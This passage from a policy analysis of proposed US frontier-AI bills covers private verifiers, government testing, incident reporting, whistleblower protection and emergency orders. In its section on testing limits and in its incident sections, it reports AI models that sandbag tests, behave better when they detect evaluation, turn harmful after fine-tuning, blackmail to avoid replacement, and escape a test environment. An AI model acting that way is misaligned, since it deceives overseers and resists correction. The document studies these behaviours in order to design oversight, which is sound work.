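The verifier sends each report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company has no formal chance to soften it first. The company then has 14 days to list the fixes it has made or plans to make, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. If the verifier later decides that new information undermines a favorable finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example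 to check another verifier's findings or to follow up on an incident.

If the verifier decides that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who would then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier makes that decision, and the section sets no deadline for making it. Anthropic's October draft has a similar weakness, since its 72 hours would start when evaluators complete their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would be better to start the 72 hours at the first credible evidence of an imminent risk and let the verifier withdraw the warning later.

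A verifier can lose its license for a misleading plan, serious failures to follow the plan, obsolete methods or loss of independence. It can also lose the license if a model it verified turns out to fall short of the standard, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the company failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to recommend more fixes than necessary to protect their licenses.

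Losing its license is nearly the only thing a verifier would have to fear. The Act would protect it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced, Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised the bill for creating verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", which overstates their accountability. Some protection is reasonable, since no small organization could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, but Congress could limit the damages for gross carelessness instead of ruling them out.

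The system would also start slowly. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the first license takes another 180 days, companies then have up to a year to hire a verifier, and the first report might take six more months:

180 + 180 + 365 + 182 = 907 days

That is about two and a half years after enactment, a year longer than the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

### Review by the National Security Agency or the Energy Department

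Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the National Security Agency would review the models. A developer would have to give the agency access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check the model for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, MeriTalk reported, but could also release it if the government did not finish the review on time.

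The deadline protects companies from a slow or vindictive agency, but it also means that the number of government testers would limit how many models the agency could review. Suppose five companies each release six new or substantially modified models a year, for a total of 30. A team that needs 60 days per review can do about six a year. Three teams would finish 18 reviews, and the other 12 models could go on sale without review. A company could make the backlog worse by submitting several models at once.

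Congress could keep the deadline for most models and drop it for any model whose early results cross a set danger threshold. The government would then have to decide on the few models that matter most, and a company could go to court if officials failed to act on its application.

The agency's review has a narrow purpose, and MeriTalk's summary mentions neither loss of control nor internal use. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is broader. Its tests would estimate the likelihood of loss of control and "scheming behavior" as well as misuse by foreign adversaries, according to Biometric Update. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start the program, and some tests would be classified. The department is a sensible choice because its nuclear weapons laboratories already do secret work and have very large computers.

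The senators would also give testers the deepest access of any of these proposals, since developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company would have to take part in testing before releasing a model, but it would meet that obligation by submitting the model, even if the model did badly. The department would use what it learns to draft a plan for permanent oversight.

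### Approval before release and resident evaluators

Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a model is released. Private verifiers would assess the model, and the government would decide whether to approve it. The main difference from the National Security Agency's review is that, under a licensing system, a product normally stays off the market if nobody acts on its application.

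Barring release until officials approve a model is the right default for a model that might help start an epidemic. It is burdensome for the many updates that fix bugs or add a language, and officials will tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them if a model they approved causes a disaster but seldom notices when they delay a useful one. A licensing law therefore needs a quick way to clear minor changes. It also does nothing about unreleased models unless the license covers internal use.

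The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would also cover internal use. In the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Rep. Maloy described the bill's purpose as bringing in "an outside set of eyes".

A resident inspector can learn things that no visiting tester would, such as that the company ran eight versions of a test and reported only the most flattering result, or that an engineer raised a concern and a manager closed the ticket. A resident inspector can also examine a model during training, when problems are easier to fix.

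Some companies have already agreed to a weaker version, which they can withdraw because no law requires it. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops in September, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly committed to having similar evaluators. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

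Resident evaluators may come to sympathize with the company staff they work alongside, or hope to be hired by the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by allowing its resident inspectors to stay at one nuclear plant for at most seven years. AI changes faster and pays better, so a two-year limit and a ban on joining the same company soon afterwards might be more suitable.

A permanent government right to read a company's files also raises a constitutional problem, because it looks a lot like a search and the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praised the access rules for auditors in Anthropic's draft but thought even these had Fourth Amendment problems. Courts have allowed warrantless inspections in some heavily regulated industries,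 including mining and gun dealing, when the statute limits what inspectors can do. The SAFE AI Act would be easier to defend in court if it listed the records and systems evaluators may see and gave companies a quick way to contest a demand.

### What a test can establish

All of these systems depend on tests, and the tests have serious limits. Breaking into a practice network shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the tester stopped too early. Researchers at Britain's AISI reported in 2026 that raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its results on simulated attacks by up to 59%. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have missed at least half of its successes.

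Testers also miss problems they do not test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in standard tests and a small trial with users, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model had become excessively flattering.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often,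 and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful and that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

A more worrying possibility is that a model could do badly on tests on purpose. In a 2025 exercise at AISI, one team trained some models to hide their skills, and colleagues could not reliably identify which ones. But the colleagues found that a little further training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought the hidden skill back. A tester who can only chat with a model cannot use this method. The FRONTIER Act's right of access to "systems" might cover this kind of testing, but Congress should state plainly that a verifier may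 train a copy of the model on the developer's secure computers and run it without safeguards.

Rare failures are another problem, because a popular model has far more conversations than any tester can try. If 10,000 test conversations produce no dangerous answer, the statistical rule used earlier gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate just below that limit would still produce almost

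100,000,000 × 0.0003 = 30,000

dangerous answers every day. A month of testing cannot rule this out, so somebody has to keep watching after release.

Finally, a model may change in the months after it passes. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious or alarming answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The FRONTIER Act would count a new fine-tuning feature as a substantial modification if it called for a new risk assessment, but a long series of small updates might never qualify. Developers could automatically rerun a short set of tests after every change and send the verifier any result that changes by more than an agreed amount.

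Testing is still useful despite these limits, but they are a reason to prefer proposals that give checkers continuing access. A tester who sees a finished model for 30 days has to trust its behavior during that time, while a resident evaluator or a verifier with access to records can compare the test results with what the model did during training and in ordinary work.

### Would competition make verifiers better or more lenient?

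Supporters of private verification think competing verifiers will invent better methods than a government office would. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues that each verifier would build a track record, and that no developer would want one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. A verifier that did biased or shoddy work could also lose its license.

A thorough verifier will often be slow and expensive. Developers have a reason to avoid incompetent verifiers who raise false alarms, but much less reason to avoid those who miss real problems.

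Shopping around does damage even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging weak safeguards to be adequate. A developer that gets one at random receives a mistaken pass 10% of the time. If it can sound out all five and hire the most favorable, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Nothing in the July bill's section on verifiers stops a developer from doing this, or from replacing a verifier after a bad report.

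Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent for independent verification. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis. More competition between agencies did not improve ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well.

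Financial auditing has a better record, partly because Congress changed the rules. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, so it risked losing a lot of money if it audited Enron strictly. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from doing most consulting for their audit clients and created a board to inspect them. The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the figure overstates the general problem, but without inspections these deficiencies would probably have gone unnoticed.

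Companies also have a financial reason to hire auditors whom investors trust. Investors want honest accounts and may charge a company more for capital if they distrust its auditor. AI developers may lack a similar reason to hire trustworthy verifiers, because the people who would die in an AI-assisted attack are mostly not their customers or investors and so have no such influence over whom they hire.

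The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from a randomized experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had some plants use auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Catastrophic risk is harder to measure than smoke, which gives a lenient auditor more discretion.

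Congress could copy this design and still have verifiers compete. The under secretary would collect fees from developers, assign the verifiers, and have a different verifier repeat part of the work. Verifiers whose findings held up would get more assignments. The July text would probably need new wording, because it has the developer "retain" its own verifier.

Aircraft certification shows what happens when the government relies too much on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system that the agency had not fully understood pushed their noses down. House investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the system. They also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39%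 of respondents with the authority to approve designs had perceived undue pressure.

An independent verifier would be in a stronger position than those employees. But an agency that does no testing of its own will struggle to tell good verifiers from bad ones. FAI agrees that the government needs its own strong measurement capability at CAISI, alongside the private verifiers.

### Finding enough testers

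Hatheway reports that most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Private owners also hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Verifiers would have to recruit from the companies they are supposed to be independent of, and rent computers from a similar group of firms.

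With about five clients, there may not be much of a market for verifiers. Five verifiers would have one client each on average, and a verifier that lost its only client would probably close. Two verifiers would be more secure but would provide little competition. Discussing OpenAI's policy blueprint, which also assumes private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that with so few laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

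*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that Congress shouldn't simply pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." But private verifiers don't have them either. The lack of tests is a reason to pay several groups to invent them, which the government could do with grants and prizes, but it doesn't explain why the developer should choose who applies them.

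Hiring is a bigger obstacle than funding. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Congress would still have had to fund it through a spending bill. At a generous $500,000 per person, including overheads, $100 million a year would pay for 200 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Leading laboratories can offer their best researchers much more, so CAISI would need special pay rules, as well as fast security clearances, to hire even a few dozen good ones.

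The July bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on how many verifiers exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are. The first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before any verifier had finished an assessment. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by December 31 and will be looking for the same scarce people. Congress could start paying for recruitment and training as soon as a bill passes, even if mandatory testing begins 18 months later.

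## Incident reports, public disclosure and whistleblowers

Even an evaluator stationed inside a company will miss things, so a regulator also needs developers to report serious incidents and publish documents about their models. Developers write these reports and documents themselves and may leave out embarrassing facts. Often only their employees can correct what the company says, and they risk their jobs by doing so.

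### Critical safety incidents

The July FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including copying or changing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it

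A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the under secretary of commerce, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Both deadlines would apply to every frontier developer, and to models that are never released outside the company.

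The report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though the under secretary may require more by regulation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the reporting office could not subpoena documents. The under secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer, but would mostly have to rely on a smaller developer's own account. Rep. Moran's House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further by giving the Commerce Department subpoena power and requiring developers to describe any known attacker, method and failed safeguard.

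Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, called July's escape from OpenAI's test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the bill would not require such an incident to be made public. Incident reports would go only to federal staff who need to know and to state attorneys general who opt in. Starting by January 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly summary that omits company names and individual cases. The reporting section also doesn't require a developer to warn the victim. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI did, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

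### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, a security engineer finds proof that an outsider has copied a frontier model's weights. The company doesn't know who did it, and the theft has not hurt anyone yet.

| Law or bill | Report due | Recipient | Does it cover the theft? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Under secretary of commerce | Yes | U.S. House of Representatives |
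| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Thursday, 9 a.m. | State Department of Financial Services | Probably not until it causes harm | FPF |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The next Monday | Commerce secretary | Yes, if the secretary has designated the model | U.S. House of Representatives |
| California's SB 53 | Tuesday, 15 days later | State Office of Emergency Services | Probably not until it causes harm | FPF |
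| AI Kill Switch Act | Tuesday, 15 days later | Department of Homeland Security | No | U.S. House of Representatives |

The two state laws set reporting deadlines but would probably not require a report based on Monday's facts. According to FPF, the state definitions require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. This is a serious flaw when model weights are stolen, because the government has the best chance of tracing a stolen copy before anyone uses it.

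The Kill Switch Act covers a system that obtains its own weights without permission, but not a person who steals them. If the engineer discovered that the model had copied the weights itself, outside a test, the company would have to report it under that bill too.

If a company learned that thieves were using its stolen model to attack a hospital's life-support systems, the FRONTIER Act would give it 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

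When the 72-hour period starts also depends on how quickly the company investigates. If a monitor had flagged strange network traffic the Friday before and nobody looked at it over the weekend, the company could argue that it had no reasonable belief until Monday, so a careful company would face an earlier deadline than a careless one. As with verifiers' referrals, it would be better to start the period at the first credible evidence.

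Moran's bill would also cover some failures that the FRONTIER Act would not. A developer would have to report attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success, and dangerous events that only luck prevented. For example, the regulator would want to know about a thief who gave up at the last password, because the next thief might keep trying.

### What the public would see

The FRONTIER Act splits information between the public and the government:

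| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Within a year of enactment or 90 days of qualifying, whichever is later | Public | Covers how the company decides on it |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | Not required for models used only internally |
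| Audit report | Large developers | Within 30 days of receiving it | Public, with redactions | Covers compliance with the framework |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Large developers | Normally every three months | Under secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Covered |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Under secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Covered |

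A transparency report would give a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It would also describe any assessments of catastrophic risk that the company made under its safety framework, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. A smaller developer would not need a framework, so it could arguably leave out the risk assessments.

Developers already publish similar documents, and some include findings that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in 84% of runs of one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced by another model.

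The safety frameworks are less informative. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify capabilities at which they would pause development. Some may have stricter unpublished rules, but outsiders cannot hold them to those.

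The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The criteria changed between the two years, so the drop may overstate the decline in disclosure. Companies disclosed least about training data, computation and what happens once people use their models. The FRONTIER Act would not require companies to cover any of these three in their transparency reports.

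The Act would do more about late reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. The Act would require the report by the day of deployment. However, giving outsiders access to a model does not count as deployment under the Act if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could call a public release a "preview" and argue that its millions of users were evaluators. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exception to a small number of named testers.

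### Redactions

A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the under secretary an unredacted copy.

Some redactions are necessary because a report explaining how testers got a model to design a pathogen would help others do the same. But nearly every safety measure is a risk-prevention mechanism, so a company could remove the passages that would show whether its safeguards work. The under secretary may set standards for the justifications, but the section gives no explicit power to order a company to restore what it removed. Congress should add that power and require companies to publish the result of a test even when they have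 good reason to hide the method.

The rules for audit reports also conflict. One provision has the developer send the under secretary a redacted copy, while the general rule on redactions requires an unredacted one. The general rule should prevail, because a regulator cannot judge whether a redaction is justified without reading the redacted text.

The section's ban on false statements applies only to statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are false or misleading. Existing law would cover incident reports, because lying to a federal agency about something material is already a federal crime. Proving what a company knew usually takes internal emails or a witness.

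### Protection for whistleblowers

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. This is nearly right. The bill's confidential channel accepts reports from any "member of the public", including employees, but it is for critical safety incidents. If an engineer found that the company had skipped the tests its framework promised, that would be a violation but not an incident. The under secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public, so an employee's warning could go unread.

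The bill also would not stop a company from firing the engineer, though the June draft would have. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a ban on retaliation as Section 113 of the draft, and FPF explains that it protected employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws. The sponsors argued that such standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), but the bill they introduced seven weeks after releasing the draft omits them.

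They may have wanted to avoid another committee. Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the House Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 and had received no markup (a session to amend and vote on a bill) by November 26, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. Sen. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate version. In late September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

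That bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies when they report a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific public danger. The last category matters most while the United States has so few AI safety laws for companies to violate. The whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief, and could report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor.

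Suppose a contractor tells the Commerce Department that a company has switched off its bioweapons filters to save money, and the company ends the contract. The contractor could file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the Labor Department had not decided the case within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and damages.

The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 2025) argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government. OpenAI, for example, had exit terms that could have cost former employees their vested shares if they criticized the company, and dropped them in 2024 after press reports.

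State law fills part of the gap. California and Illinois require frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. FPF notes that the June draft did not include these requirements. But California's special protections apply only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network technician who saw someone transferring model weights out of the company might have to rely on more general laws.

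Lau and colleagues mention no whistleblower protections in their account of Trahan's November revision. The June language would be easy to restore, and it should cover contractors, since outside testers see some of the most worrying behavior.

### Would reports expose secrets or bury the regulator?

An office that holds every developer's incident reports and unredacted documents would be an obvious target for spies. The FRONTIER Act directs the under secretary to restrict access, but its reporting section does not exempt the reports from public records laws. Federal law protects trade secrets, but state attorneys general would also hold copies, and state laws vary. Congress could adopt the exemption found in both the Kill Switch Act and Moran's bill, which applies to federal, state and local records laws.

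A reporting rule could also produce too many reports. US banks filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, more than anyone could read closely. They file so many partly because a bank can get into trouble for missing a case but seldom for reporting too many. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of such reports. That figure may be too low, because banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful and an investigator may use a report without telling the bank.

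AI developers could produce a similar flood if the law covered every small act of disobedience. Moran's bill covers behavior that suggests a model is trying to get around its safeguards, with an exception for some tests. Suppose each of five companies runs 10 million agent tasks a day, and one task in a million qualifies:

5 × 10 × 365 = 18,250 reports a year

If each report took two hours to review, the office would need about 20 full-time staff. If one task in 100,000 qualified, it would need about 200, as many as the June draft's entire CAISI budget would have paid for. The regulator could instead ask for immediate reports of serious cases and a monthly count of minor ones, with a few examples. A sudden rise in the count might be more informative than any single report.

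Aviation handles minor cases well by protecting people who report them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and others to report mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and has subpoena power.

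The July FRONTIER Act offers no such protection, so a company would have to send the government evidence that might support a case against it. Moran's bill protects companies too much. Courts and agencies could use a report against the developer that filed it only to enforce the reporting rules, and governments could not use the information "to regulate" that developer. They could still use it to prevent a risk to the public, but a company ordered to fix its security would surely argue that the order was regulation. A better rule would protect companies from penalties for honest mistakes that they report promptly, but still let the government order repairs.

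The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022, was cybersecurity's version of the crash investigators. It published a detailed investigation of a break-in at Microsoft. But it had no subpoena power and no basis in statute, and the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating the hacking of telephone companies, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. Rep. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, has proposed a successor in the ROOT CAUSE Act that would also investigate major AI-linked cyberattacks. The new board could recommend changes but not enforce them, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A statute would make the board much harder to abolish. It should also investigate accidents like July's, in which the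 attacker was a developer's own model.

Even after Congress passes a reporting law, the first report can take years to arrive. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the regulations that would put the requirement into effect. Reporting under the FRONTIER Act could stall in the same way, because developers would have to file through a channel that the under secretary would have 180 days to create. Congress could have developers report to CAISI from the day the law takes effect until that channel opens.

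## The regulator, penalties, emergency orders and liability

The bills make different agencies responsible for reading incident reports and acting on them. Committee politics may explain some of the differences. The FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Saxena. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee and would give authority to the Department of Homeland Security. Lau and colleagues mention reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, a lot may depend on Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles she wants AI legislation to follow.

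### Who would enforce the law

| Regulator | Proposal | Expertise | Staff and money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under secretary of commerce | FRONTIER Act | CAISI already tests frontier models in the same department | None specified | The commerce secretary picks the under secretary |
| Department of Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | Defending networks; little on AI itself | Large, but weakened by cuts | Answers to the president |
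| Energy Department | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Weapons science, secret research, very large computers | Large | Answers to the president; works with AI companies |
| National Security Agency | American AI Security Act | Hacking and codes; less on biology | Large and mostly secret | Part of the military; wants strong AI for its own use |
| New department | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None until it hires | Starts from nothing | Answers to the president |
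| Industry-funded body | None of the main bills | Could match industry salaries | Fees from members | Far from the president, close to the companies |

CAISI's experience is the best argument for putting the regulator in the Commerce Department. But the July FRONTIER Act, unlike the June draft, does not mention CAISI. One line in its definitions section creates the regulator, an under secretary for AI security appointed by the commerce secretary. The bill requires no Senate vote, fixed term or technical qualifications for the post, and it sets no staff or budget. The commentary *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* discusses this problem.

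CAISI is small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, while Britain's AISI has had about £66 million a year. The full $10 million would pay for 20 people at the $500,000 per person assumed earlier, although CAISI can also borrow staff from the rest of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's exact headcount is uncertain.

The July bill would let the under secretary charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The rest of the regulator's funding would depend on Congress's yearly spending bills. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the nuclear industry, and Congress could let the AI regulator do the same. If five very large developers split a $100 million annual budget, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.6% of the $3.3 billion a year that a developer must spend on AI to be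 in the top tier.

Even a well-funded office would have only 180 days to write three sets of regulations, with public comment on each. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized OpenAI's policy blueprint for reading like a list of obligations when it is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because the office needs its own experts before it can judge a verifier's methods, and it needs to license a verifier before anyone can assess a model.

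Homeland Security has more people, mainly in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in June that cuts had eliminated decades of cyber-threat expertise at federal agencies. Senate appropriators have since proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA and protections for its staffing, according to MeriTalk. Those measures would help with cyberattacks but not much with pathogens or with models that deceive their developers.

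The Energy Department is working with leading AI companies on its own research program, so it would be testing its partners. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974 because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation.

A new department would avoid the loyalties of an existing agency but would take time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it, even though it was able to take over staff from existing agencies. Rep. Jayapal's framework would create a smaller body, the National AI Charter Authority. Charter fees would fund it, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

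The industry-funded option would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. FINRA can pay high salaries and does not depend on Congress for money. It can also expel one of its more than 3,000 member firms with little loss of income. But a similar body funded by five large AI developers would get about a fifth of its budget from each, which would make it much harder to punish any of them.

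None of the government options is independent of the president. Congress has protected some regulators by giving their commissioners fixed terms, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such commissions while their lawsuits continued. The Commerce Department is probably the best choice if Congress writes CAISI into the law, funds it through fees, and lets it borrow the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Security Agency's hackers. The under secretary should also need Senate confirmation, which would at least force a president to defend an unqualified nominee in public.

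### An emergency order, step by step

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act is to suspend or restrict a frontier model. Under section 8 of the July House text, only the commerce secretary could use it. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

If a model already on sale turned out to be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and its developer refused to withdraw it, the secretary would first make a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would then get notice and a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Act sets no minimum time for these steps, and the secretary could skip them by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to allow them.

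The regulator then issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions, the deadline for compliance and the conditions for lifting the order. It must also explain how the developer could remove the danger, if that is possible. The order can cover just some uses of a model, such as answering biology questions from unvetted customers.

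Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by distilling the banned model into a new one. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to an independent rival that distilled the same model.

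| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 3 | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

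At the hearing, the secretary must present the evidence behind the order and prove that it is adequate. In federal contracting law, "adequate evidence" means enough to support a reasonable belief, which is a much lower standard than proof that something is probably true. An officer the secretary chooses may preside, so the hearing is unlikely to go against the department.

A final order requires a full written finding. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the order also requires a technical assessment that applies them, so a secretary who wants to avoid the extra work has a reason not to publish any. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The developer can ask for the order to be lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

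If both sides use all their time, the schedule leaves the secretary only five days after the hearing decision to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses. A final order is valid only if issued while a provisional order is in effect, and the secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A secretary who missed the day 45 deadline would therefore have to let the dangerous model back on the market until new evidence appeared. Congress could prevent this by letting a judge extend the provisional order for two weeks.

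Developers cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaces it, unless they argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. If the model brought in $10 million a day, the developer would lose $450 million in revenue. The public might not learn the reasons for the suspension, because the Act requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

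After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary" or unlawful. An order is not arbitrary if the official reasoned sensibly, even if the judge thinks the decision was wrong.

### Orders from a judge or from Homeland Security

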